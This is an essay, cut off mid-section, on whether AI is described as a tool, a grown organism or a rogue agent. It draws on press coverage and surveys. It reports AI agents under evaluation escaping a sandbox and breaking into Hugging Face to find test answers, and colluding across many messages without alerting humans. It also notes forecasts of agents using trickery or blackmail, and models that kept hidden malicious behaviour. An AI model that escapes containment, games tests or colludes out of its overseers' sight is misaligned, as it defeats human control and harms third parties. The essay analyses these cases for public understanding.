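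Gwern's prediction that economic pressure would favor agents over tools has come true, and companies now sell agents that write software and operate computers. His argument about intelligence is weaker than it seems, because an agent that can refrain from acting may not do so when it should. Commercial pressure also does not make a limit on agents impossible. Governments forbid many profitable things, and Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to remain. Anyone who wants AI to remain a tool therefore has to explain who would enforce that limit.

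Some people want AI to be built as a tool for reasons other than safety. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that the industry's pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power and wealth in an engineering elite. They want developers to build systems that add to human creativity and cooperation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler offers a design that might satisfy both these critics and people worried about safety. He thinks researchers based their picture of superintelligence, a single mind pursuing its goals, on an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes instead a large collection of AI services, each doing its own task, which together could do anything the single mind could. People could get the benefits without building such a mind, but the design would not stop anyone from building one.

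The physicist Anthony Aguirre turned the demand into a legal programme in his essay "Keep the Future Human" (2025). He directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The essay distinguishes three properties of an AI system: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has considerable autonomy but can only drive. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent at one task and acts only when asked. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems that have one or two of these properties to a high degree, and he calls them tools. He wants nobody to build a system with all three, because it could replace people and escape their control.

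Aguirre would enforce this partly by capping the computing power used to train a model at 10<sup>27</sup> calculations and by limiting the power used to run it. He would also make developers of systems that combine all three properties liable for harm even without proof of negligence, and make their executives personally liable. Developers whose systems stayed weak, narrow or passive would face lighter rules. Aguirre's law would apply before a system existed, whereas Montgomery wanted the law to wait until somebody put AI to a particular use.

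A rule that applies to agents but not to chatbots is hard to write, because a chatbot becomes an agent when somebody gives it access to a computer and lets it run in a loop. A customer may be able to do this without the developer's help, so an inspector who examined only the model might not know which kind it was. Computing power is easier to measure, but it is a rough substitute because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount. A cap on computing power would also have to hold in every country with enough chips to exceed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2023 how that might work. He told US senators that few companies make the necessary chips and that the United States has power over those companies, which could help it set standards that other countries would have to follow. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

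### Altman and his chief scientist

Three years later, in September 2026, Altman's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that people may be used to thinking of AI as tools, but that "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives". He expected these agents to win people's cooperation by bargaining, trickery or blackmail.

Altman and Pachocki differ partly because they were discussing different products. Altman was talking about GPT-4, which mostly answered what a user typed, whereas Pachocki was writing about systems that use computers and work with one another. But Altman also advised people to keep talking about AI as a tool, without setting a time limit, and Pachocki gives a reason why that advice might not last. Altman's division of responsibility between the company and the user depends on someone being able to tell a bad tool from a bad use. Pachocki expects that an agent trained and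 instructed to commit crimes will probably go further than its operator intended. Investigators would then struggle to say where the operator's misuse ended and the agent's own misbehaviour began.

Altman and Pachocki are closer on policy than their metaphors suggest. Altman's licences and Pachocki's compulsory safety standards would both apply before anyone uses a model. Altman's request for licences fit awkwardly with his description of GPT-4 as a tool, because it concerned what a model could do, not what people did with it. The request fits Pachocki's description better.

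## Is AI grown or built?

Altman's tool and Pachocki's alien rest on different answers to the factual question of how much of an AI system its developers made. Pachocki's phrase "grown more than designed" already had a history in the industry. Clark told his Berkeley audience that developers set the right starting conditions, "stick a scaffold in the ground" and get something too complex for them to have designed. Half a year earlier, his colleague Dario Amodei had credited much the same idea to Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, who studies the inner workings of models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares a model to a plant. A gardener chooses the species, puts up a trellis and provides water and light. These roughly determine where the plant grows, but the gardener can't predict its exact shape.

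### What people choose and what nobody writes

People make many decisions when they train a language model. They choose its architecture, meaning how its numbers connect, and they select and filter the text. They write the objective, which is the error or reward that training tries to improve, and pick the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the numbers. They also approve the computing budget and decide when to stop and whether to release the result. Some choices concern particular skills. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematics research with more effort, but has put other work first. In a companion post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI stated that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", even as AI agents do more of the research.

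Nobody writes a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers that represent things such as a city or a tone of voice, or many of the resulting behaviours. Amodei contrasts this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but nobody can say precisely why a model summarising a financial document chose one word over another.

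The tool metaphor is based on the decisions developers make, and the alien metaphor on the parts of the system that nobody wrote. Monster stories need both, since the creature has to surprise a maker whose own choices led to it. The training text behind the ghost metaphor fits neither description well, because developers choose it but other people wrote it.

One case at OpenAI involved both deliberate decisions and surprises. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their figures of speech. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. Staff investigated again when GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had picked a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's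 responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins.

Developers had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. Staff compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, and the reward tended to favour the answers with them in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked. But the models also began to mention goblins more often outside the Nerdy setting, where developers had never applied the reward. Developers sometimes reuse a model's answers as training examples for later models, which can reinforce a habit, and staff found many goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. They removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so they had to add an instruction to OpenAI's coding product to limit mentions of goblins.

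Nobody designed the goblins, so "built" is misleading if it means that somebody intended them. But they came from a reward that people had written and could remove. The investigation took months, even though the habit was harmless and easy to count. A tendency to mislead users would be much harder to find by searching for a word.

### The gardener's excuse

Three days after Pachocki's essay appeared, the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) carried a reply that objected to the word "grown". *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us", came from a WeChat account called 底线思维 ("bottom-line thinking"). The unnamed writer grants that Pachocki sounds sincere, but argues that his phrase turns engineers into gardeners, who have only limited liability for a plant because they water it while nature supplies the seed and the weather. Some of the responsibility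 for what a model does then passes to nature.

The writer replies that people write the objective, filter the data, approve the budget and press the buttons that end training and release the model. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's numbers, is a deterministic process that people define at every step, and nothing like a seed sprouting. People understand the principle perfectly well, but not the representations inside the model.

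Amodei would agree with most of that. In a footnote he lists economies, snowflakes and cellular automata among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The rule of the best-known one, the Game of Life, can be written in a few lines, but there is no general way to predict what a starting pattern will do without running it. So an AI model could come from a fully specified procedure and still surprise the people who specified it.

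The concern about blame deserves more attention, since calling AI "grown" can make a company's choices sound like natural events. But growing or keeping something unpredictable has never been much of an excuse for the harm it does. Under the traditional common-law rule, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however carefully they kept it. Clark and Pachocki also use the word "grown" while asking for more obligations on companies like their own, which suggests they aren't using it to avoid responsibility.

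The writer's second main argument is that people can control things they cannot explain. Nobody can trace every cause of a financial crisis, yet nobody concludes that markets have escaped human control and that the world must shut its stock exchanges. The writer considers the inference that unexplained systems are uncontrollable the most important flaw in Pachocki's essay.

The logic is right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But the example of markets supports Pachocki more than the writer allows, because governments control markets partly by slowing or pausing them. Since the crash of 1987, American exchanges have had rules for halting trading when prices fall too far in a day, even if nobody can yet explain the fall. The slowdowns Pachocki hopes for are more like a trading halt than a permanent closure.

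Whether people can control a system they can't explain also depends on the system, and the Hugging Face break-in is a bad precedent. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, describes how it happened. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, researchers loosened the safety restrictions but kept the models off the open internet. The models found a flaw in the barrier, got online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test and broke into its servers. The commentary compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. People had made all the decisions on the Huxiu writer's list, including the decision to loosen the restrictions,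 and they still lost control for a time. A better barrier might have held, and people could design one without a theory of the model's mind, but they would still have to guess what the model might try.

The writer also points out an apparent contradiction in Pachocki's position. Pachocki admits that developers can rely less and less on reading a model's reasoning, but he proposes building an automated AI researcher to help solve alignment. That would mean using something nobody understands to fix the lack of understanding, though the writer concedes that scientists have used instruments before they understood them. How serious this problem is depends on whether people can check the automated researcher's results. They can check a mathematical proof without trusting its author, but it is much harder to check a claim that a new model will stay honest in situations nobody has tested.

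The writer's argument from Kant is less successful, partly because it rebuts a claim that Pachocki never made. Kant held that anything people can experience must fit the forms of human understanding, including cause and effect. An AI that rewrites code or disturbs a power grid is already a cause in the world, so the writer concludes that it cannot be unknowable in principle. On this view, what's missing is a mature theory of how these models generalise, which ordinary science can supply. But Pachocki wrote that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and seem unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. The stronger claim, that AI is unknowable in principle, came from the alarmed retelling at 凤凰网. Fitting Kant's categories also doesn't make something predictable. Earthquakes fit them, and nobody can say when the next one will strike.

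### Yan Shi's puppet

The Huxiu writer blames the trained scientist's leap on the stories the scientist grew up with, and takes Robert Louis Stevenson's *Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (1886) as the model. Jekyll drinks a potion to separate the good in himself from the evil. At first he can call up Hyde and dismiss him at will, then he needs larger doses, and in the end Hyde appears without any potion and Jekyll can stop him only by dying. The writer finds the same plot in the stories of the golem, Frankenstein and Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Behind it, in the writer's view, is the Christian sequence of creation, fall, judgement and salvation. In Silicon Valley's version, runaway AI progress replaces the Last Judgement, alignment replaces salvation, and the researchers who saw the curves first are the prophets who know the date. Hyde was inside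 Jekyll from the start, so on this reading the fear of rebellious creations is a fear of human sin.

The writer maintains that China has no such tradition and gives the story of Yan Shi as a counterexample. It comes from the *Liezi*, a Daoist book that took its final form around the fourth century. In Book 5, which Lionel Giles translated in 1912, the craftsman Yan Shi presents King Mu of Zhou with a figure that walks, sings in tune and dances in time. The king takes it for a man. Near the end, it winks at his concubines, and the furious king is about to have Yan Shi executed when Yan Shi pulls the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The writer's moral is that when people suspect that a puppet has come to life, its maker should open it up and let them look.

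The writer leaves out the rest of the story, in which the king finds a complete set of artificial organs inside the figure. Once it is whole again, he takes out the heart, and the mouth can't speak. Without the liver the eyes can't see, and without the kidneys the legs can't walk. Only then is he delighted, and he takes Yan Shi and the figure home with him. Seeing the glue and leather saved the craftsman's life, but the king learned how the figure worked by removing its parts one at a time.

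There is also more fear in the story than the writer suggests. The figure does something alarming in front of a king, whose first impulse is to kill its maker, and the text never explains whether Yan Shi meant it to wink. Nobody offers Yan Shi the gardener's excuse. The patient look inside the figure was unusual for the genre. According to The World of Chinese (2025), ancient Chinese writers often marvelled at moving figures but explained how they worked vaguely or not at all. Other Asian stories have dangerous machines too. An article in The Conversation retells an Indian legend in which a king hides the Buddha's relics underground and sets automata to guard them, whirling like the wind and slashing at intruders. These guards are obedient, which fits the writer's claim that the rebellious creation is a Western speciality. They are closer to Wiener's machines, which do harm by carrying out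 their instructions.

Even if the writer is right about the stories, that doesn't show the danger is unreal. The origin of a fear is a good reason to look again at the evidence for it, and the boat circling its barrel and the break-in at Hugging Face are evidence that didn't come from fiction.

### The warning in Qiushi

Two months after the Huxiu essay, a far more authoritative Chinese publication expressed the fear that the Huxiu writer had called Western. 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the print edition of Qiushi, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay also describes signs of continued self-evolution in advanced agents, whose abilities traditional assessments struggle to predict. Pachocki makes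 much the same points in arguing for caution. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a digest on the journal's website, repeated Qiushi's warnings eleven days later, so the editors evidently didn't regard them as a slip.

The November essay names no Western story or scientist in its warning, and it concludes that AI must always remain under human control. This weakens the case one could make that the worry is imported from the West. The July commentary on the break-in does borrow freely from Western sources, including the *Terminator* films, the paperclip maximiser and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely. It also gives the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who expect an AI takeover are projecting their own behaviour onto machines.

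The essay ends by calling on people to ride AI well, as a "thousand-li horse", the fabled steed that can cover some 500 kilometres in a day. The image is Xi Jinping's, and 王 (2026), in *准确把握人工智能的发展逻辑与治理路径*, quotes him as wanting this horse to run both fast and steadily. Other Chinese commentary prefers to describe AI as a tool, and 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, calls it first of all an advanced tool that people created. The horse image falls somewhere between a tool and a creature. People breed and train horses but don't design their muscles or moods, and a rider is still responsible for letting a horse trample somebody. The image also assumes that there is a rider and that the rider is strong enough, which the warning earlier in the essay puts in doubt.

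The two Chinese essays agree about power. The Huxiu writer calls a general slowdown an "asymmetric brake", because it would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. On this view, international coordination becomes a barrier to entry, outside audits become the power to certify, and safety standards become a way to write today's ranking into law, as export controls on chip-making equipment already have. The Qiushi essay also objects to unilateral export controls and to small clubs of countries that impose their own standards. These are serious objections to some ways of slowing down, and Pachocki doesn't answer them, but they have no bearing on whether anybody understands the models.

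The writer is less convincing in arguing that fear is already stopping America from building data centres. The evidence is a Gallup survey from March 2026, in which seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, and at least 20 projects that public opposition stopped in the first quarter. But in the same passage the writer attributes the opposition to concerns about electricity bills, water and land, which have little to do with fear of a Frankenstein's monster.

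### Looking inside

If researchers could open a model as Yan Shi opened his puppet, the case for "built" would be much stronger, and they have made real progress towards doing so. According to Amodei, researchers at Anthropic found early on that most of a language model's "neurons", its small computing units, each respond to many unrelated concepts, so neurons don't have distinct functions as the puppet's organs did. Around 2023 they and others began using a technique from signal processing to find combinations of neurons that each correspond to one recognisable idea, such as hedging or music that expresses discontent. They call these combinations features, and found more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model.

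Researchers can turn a feature up or down and watch what changes. When they turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. They can also trace how one feature activates another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell whether the model had first identified the state as Texas or had memorised the pairing.

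Anthropic also tested this by having one team deliberately train a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and asking several other teams to find out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of the tools for looking inside the model. The result favours the Huxiu writer's view that the gaps in understanding are a debt science can pay, although the test was easier because the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

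Much also remains to be understood. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million found would be about 3 percent of that. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, the chains of features like the one from Dallas to Austin, and he expects there are millions. In April 2025 he was willing to bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

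Prediction is a stricter test than explanation. OpenAI's staff explained the goblins after the fact, mostly by comparing the models' answers. If developers could usually predict, before a training run, which habits a new reward would cause and where else those habits would spread, there would be little reason to say that AI is grown. If unplanned habits keep appearing, and fixes that pass every test keep failing later, "grown" is the better description.

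So far the evidence favours the view that AI is grown. Qureshi summarises an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the experiment in which training on insecure code made a model broadly malicious. Evans tried three repairs: mixing in good data, retraining the model to behave well, and giving it an innocent explanation for the bad code. The repaired models seemed almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the malicious behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the original training. Evans guesses that models mostly act through humanlike characters rather than concluding that there is an alien underneath, although he thinks some drive to maximise reward may exist outside those characters.

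Pachocki adds that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and that the results get harder to interpret as models improve. For now, "grown" is therefore the better word for how a model gets its behaviour. But the Huxiu writer's list of human decisions is still the right place to start when working out who is accountable for something that goes wrong.

The writer's last proposal, which follows from the story of Yan Shi, is that AI companies should work openly, and it is a good one. On this reading, Jekyll's mistake was to work alone behind a locked door, and OpenAI repeated it by hiding the reasoning of o1-preview from users. Pachocki admits in a footnote that a secondary reason for hiding it was to stop others from using it to train their own models. The writer prefers the approach of Chinese companies that have published the full weights (the adjusted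 numbers) of models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Outsiders can take those models apart and test what each piece does, which they cannot do with GPT-6 Astra. If a company keeps its weights secret, the nearest substitute is an independent auditor with access to them, but the writer has already dismissed outside audits as a grab for power.

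## Which images the press and the public use

The people who argue over whether AI is grown or built mostly develop it or write about it for a living. Everyone else may picture it differently. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) studied the public's view by asking nearly 13,000 Americans to finish the sentence "AI is like".

The researchers recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, at a rate of about 1,000 a month between May 2023 and August 2024. They lost four months to technical problems, leaving twelve. The samples closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age, though people who take paid online surveys are probably more at ease with computers than most. The researchers asked participants "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and told them there were no wrong answers. They blocked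 pasting and threw out 276 responses that looked too much like ChatGPT's. The final set had 11,790 responses.

To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar lists. A clustering program then sorted about 80 percent of the answers into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 groups. For example, they put answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef combining ingredients and called the group "synthesizer". They then assigned each leftover answer to the nearest group if it was close enough. About one answer in ten remained ungrouped.

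| Image | Share of answers | What people compared AI to |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A calculator, an engine, a hammer, a Swiss Army knife |
| Brain | 10% | An extra brain that reasons but has no emotions |
| Search engine | 9% | Google, if it gave answers instead of links |
| Assistant | 8% | A personal assistant who sometimes makes mistakes |
| Robot | 8% | Robots from films, such as the Terminator |
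| Computer | 7% | A very powerful computer or program |
| Library | 5% | An encyclopedia, or a librarian who knows every book |
| Future shaper | 5% | The arrival of smartphones; a tech fad |
| Genie | 4% | A genie, a wizard, a fortune-teller |
| Mirror | 4% | A distorted mirror, an echo chamber |
| Child | 4% | A child who learns from the people around it |
| Synthesizer | 3% | A painter or chef who combines materials |
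| Teacher | 3% | A professor, a coach |
| Friend | 2% | A clever friend, not always a reliable one |
| Lifeform | 2% | A plant, a tree, an ecosystem |
| Animal | 2% | A dog learning tricks, a tame wolf |
| Unexplored realm | 2% | The ocean, a jungle, outer space |
| God | 1% | An all-knowing deity |
| Folklore character | 1% | A fairy godmother, Icarus, the devil |
| Thief | 0.5% | A plagiarist who also takes people's jobs |

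The participants most often described AI as a tool, and about as often as a brain. About a third described it as a device or a store of information, a group that includes tools, search engines, computers and libraries. About 17 percent described it as an assistant, teacher, friend or child.

Monsters, aliens and ghosts do not have their own groups. The Terminator is grouped with robots and the devil with folklore characters. Outer space is grouped with unexplored realms, but the people who chose such realms mostly wrote about discovery and wonder. One participant compared AI to a ghost because it can help you but might not be good, which is unrelated to Karpathy's idea of a replica distilled from human documents. Vallor's mirror was more common, at 4 percent, though the people who chose it had presumably not read her work.

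Some comparisons to an alien may have been counted in another group, or in the tenth of answers that fit none. The survey also asked how AI works, which tends to make people think of a mechanism. A question about what AI might do to the world could well have produced more monsters. Still, AI researchers had been sharing the shoggoth image for months when the survey began, and nothing like it was a common answer.

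### Warmer, more human, slightly less able

Cheng and colleagues also scored every metaphor for how human it makes AI seem. They replaced "AI" with a blank and used a language model to compare the probability of "he" or "she" filling it with the probability of "it". For example, "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. They scored warmth (how kind or friendly AI seems) and competence (how able it seems) by measuring how close each answer was in meaning to words that people associate with those qualities or their opposites.

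Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. Images of AI as a teacher, friend, assistant, child, robot or god became significantly more common, while computers, search engines, synthesizers and mirrors became less common. Cheng and colleagues link the change to the spread of AI assistants and the release of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. This is plausible because someone who has chatted with a program for a year is less likely to think of it as a database.

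The warmth scores are rough. They run from −1 to 1, so the size of a percentage rise depends on where zero is set. Some scores are plainly wrong. "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" were scored as warm, and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such mistakes should partly cancel out over thousands of answers. The trend towards human images is probably real, because it also appears in the counts of teachers and computers, which don't depend on the warmth scores.

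Participants then said how much they trusted AI and whether they intended to use it. Their age, gender and ethnicity, the date and how much they already used AI together explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 images explained another 3 percent, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6, for a total of 21 percent. The same additions raised the explained variation in willingness to use AI from 10 to 18 percent. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it little, and people who called it a brain or a god tended to trust it more. But most of the variation in trust among Americans had no visible connection with their metaphors.

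The direction of the connection is also unclear. Someone may start to call a chatbot an assistant because they find it useful at work every day. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether the metaphors change behaviour. Participants also gave their metaphors before answering the questions about trust, and writing "thief" may put a person in a less trusting mood.

A human image and trust don't always go together either. Women trusted AI less than men did but described it in more human terms. Non-white participants and older participants described AI in more human terms and also trusted it more, which surprised the researchers. Non-white participants were more likely to choose a genie or a god, and white participants a search engine. Cheng and colleagues worry that magical or friendly images encourage people to rely on AI too much, and suggest that "tool" may be a more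 accurate image. That was reasonable advice about the chatbots people used during the survey, which mostly answered typed questions. By the summer of 2026, advocates of more human language for AI agents argued that "tool" had become misleading.

### Counting words in the news

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 English-language articles that 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East published between 2022 and 2024. The study combined automatic analysis with manual reading to find wording that gives language models a human-like mind. Such wording appeared but did not dominate, and the amount varied more between outlets than between regions. This suggests that it is largely a matter of newsroom habit, which an editor could change.

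Studies like this are hard to compare. Stone (2026) complains in *Narrative Frames* that researchers who analyse political metaphors usually invent their own categories for each study, so two of them can read the same articles and produce different lists. Stone proposes a common list of 49 frames, made by sorting 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a general database of metaphors, into themes and comparing the result with 82 earlier studies. The list gives researchers a way to sort metaphors but doesn't yet show how often anyone uses them.

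A list that isn't drawn from writing about AI could help researchers notice which images are missing from a debate. One of Stone's examples is the race, which emphasises speed over safety. Politicians often describe AI development as a race between countries, but this image isn't among the 20 groups that Cheng and colleagues found, probably because they asked how AI works, and a race describes how companies and governments behave.

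### "Went rogue"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The event is useful for comparing the words people use for AI because so many people described it within a few weeks, mostly from the same evidence.

OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Altman called it "a significant security incident" in a statement quoted in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). That article's headline is more dramatic than the statement, as is the first sentence of Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). Both articles attribute the idea of a rogue AI to OpenAI, but neither puts "went rogue" in quotation marks. The image also appears in the headlines of Nolan's *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking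 event on its AI models gone rogue*.

People use "rogue" for an elephant that has left its herd and turned dangerous, or for a trader who makes secret bets with a bank's money. Both were under some kind of control and escaped it. A bank that calls a trader rogue is usually suggesting that the trader alone was at fault, but regulators ask who was supposed to be supervising. After Nick Leeson's hidden losses sank Barings Bank in 1995, the official inquiry also found a serious failure of controls at the bank.

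Some experts objected to the phrase at once. Scientific American noted that "rogue" suggests rebellion or malice, and quoted Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, who rejected it. He said the agent had done what its testers asked, and "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, suspected that the companies might have intended the phrase to confuse people about what AI can do. Whether or not they did, describing a product as breaking out of a locked room makes it sound powerful, which could help OpenAI sell access to its products.

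Woodward's word isn't neutral either, because calling something a cheat implies that it knows the rules. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objects to "cheating" and even "hacking", and writes that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. Avoiding "hacking" goes too far, because the agents got into another company's private systems without permission, and most people would call that hacking if a script had done it.

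### Patel's civilizations

On 26 August OpenAI published its findings, and two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published a report of their own. Together the two reports ran to nearly 130 pages. Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel posted what he called a plain English version, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026). It describes three secret AI civilizations that appeared inside OpenAI one after another. Patel compares the second civilization's first leader to Philip of Macedon and the agent that takes over to Alexander the Great. Agents become "giddy with excitement" when they find one another, and later they die. Some give up their own chance of passing a test to get information for the rest, and he likens them to soldiers who run into enemy fire so that their platoon can learn which routes the enemy is watching.

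The next day Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called the post "dangerously misleading". Hurley (2026) reports in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that Seth agreed the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and OpenAI's testing needed to be much better. But he objected to the post's language, which, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he thought could distract people from OpenAI's lax precautions and might lead some to conclude that the agents are conscious and should have legal rights.

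Other critics concentrated on the first of these objections. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that "the model did not want to escape" and that people should instead look at the race between AI companies, which rewards them for neglecting security. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, points out that neither official report mentions a civilization. She borrows the term "unspeak" from the author Steven Poole for words that carry a hidden argument, and thinks "civilization" is one, because readers start to imagine a society with motives before anyone has shown that it exists. She makes the same objection to "lab", which makes a company trying to raise billions of dollars sound like a scientific institution. Her strongest point is that OpenAI, by its own admission, had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them, which is easy to forget in a story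 about Alexander the Great.

Patel answered in an addendum that the agents themselves wrote about a "collective", and that nobody could make sense of what they did without words such as intention and collaboration. He said that if he came across an alien species that behaved like this, he would not hesitate to call it a civilization. Pachocki calls AI alien to warn that it may not follow human principles, whereas Patel imagines aliens to justify describing AI in human terms.

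The agents' own words are weak evidence for his choice, since models trained on human writing are likely to write about sacrifice wherever a person would. One passage Patel quotes also supports a less dramatic reading. The agent says its own prospects are "maybe already near zero" and concludes that sacrifice is rational, so it may have thought it had nothing to lose. Patel replies that other agents did think they were giving something up, and that even the ones with no hope of passing chose to help other agents instead of alerting a person.

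That last observation is the most worrying, and it doesn't depend on any view about feelings. According to the METR and Redwood report, many agents wrote that what the group was doing was unethical, but none of those agents tried to tell a human. Ezra Klein made the same point with a family image in an interview quoted by Fowler (2026) in *Fragments*. He said that across hundreds of thousands of messages, the agents never asked the "researchers, programmers, parents" at the AI companies whether they wanted any of this.

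### Do human words predict better?

The better argument for describing AI in human terms is practical. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, claims that treating AI systems as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as stochastic parrots. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", arguing that people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and stupid than they are. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon wrote that picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people for the future better than the alternative.

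The incident provides about half the support this argument needs. If more than a thousand students were sitting an exam that many of them couldn't pass, and they discovered that they could message one another, anyone would expect them to start sharing answers. Someone thinking about a thousand copies of a faulty program might not expect the copies to do this, particularly if they were working on different tasks.

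But comparing the agents with people would also have led to a wrong prediction. Patel admits that before he read the reports he had doubted such a thing could happen, partly because he expected some of the agents to inform on the others, as somebody usually does in a human conspiracy of that size. He jokes that the Mafia would envy their silence, which suggests that the agents were unlike a human group in the way that matters most to anyone trying to catch them.

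Where people work doesn't explain their disagreement about how to describe AI, since colleagues disagree too. Hurley describes a theory that people at Google see AI as a normal technology while people at Anthropic treat it as a kind of person. The theory started from two posts. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked researchers to drop words like "suicide" for an agent's shutdown, and Andy Hall of Anthropic wrote about a hive mind whose members threw "their digital bodies against electric wires". But Shevlin also works at Google DeepMind, and he disagrees with Kasirzadeh. At OpenAI, Altman still says AI is a tool, and Roon disagrees. Hurley found something like agreement only at Anthropic.

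The media were divided as well. Farrier (2026) complains in *Please Stop It* that Kevin Roose, the columnist who had introduced the shoggoth to newspaper readers, told listeners to a *New York Times* podcast that the agents were curious and "really want to succeed". PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* calls the agents "the culprit" and reports that they conspired. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026), the Anthropic co-founder who had talked about creatures in the dark a year earlier, admired the agents' "selflessness", which he thought made them a scary foe. Pillay (2026) wrote about the agents' culture rather than their characters in *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous*. The Gizmodo reporter who covered the quarrel agreed that the agents were not conscious, but admitted using "groupthink" and "altruism" in an earlier article.

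A single short article can contain several of these images. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) compares AI agents to Romans and humanity to barbarians. The next paragraph compares AI models to a herd of horses that developers corral with harnesses. Neither image is absurd, but a reader who takes the first seriously will want military defenses against AI, while one who takes the second seriously will want developers to have better ways of controlling it.

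Some writers preferred not to describe AI as a character. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, wanted something closer to the reports that American investigators write after a plane crash. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, compares the incident with a program that a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released in November 1988. It copied itself from machine to machine more successfully than he had planned and infected some 6,000 computers within a day, about a tenth of the internet at the time. People could be alarmed by the program without thinking it wanted anything, and they did not lose sight of who was responsible, since they still call it the Morris worm. The comparison does not hold for the choice of targets, because Morris wrote his program to spread through weak points in networks, whereas nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

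### One sentence in three languages

The choice of image affects who seems to have acted. This is easiest to see in a single sentence, such as "AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems."

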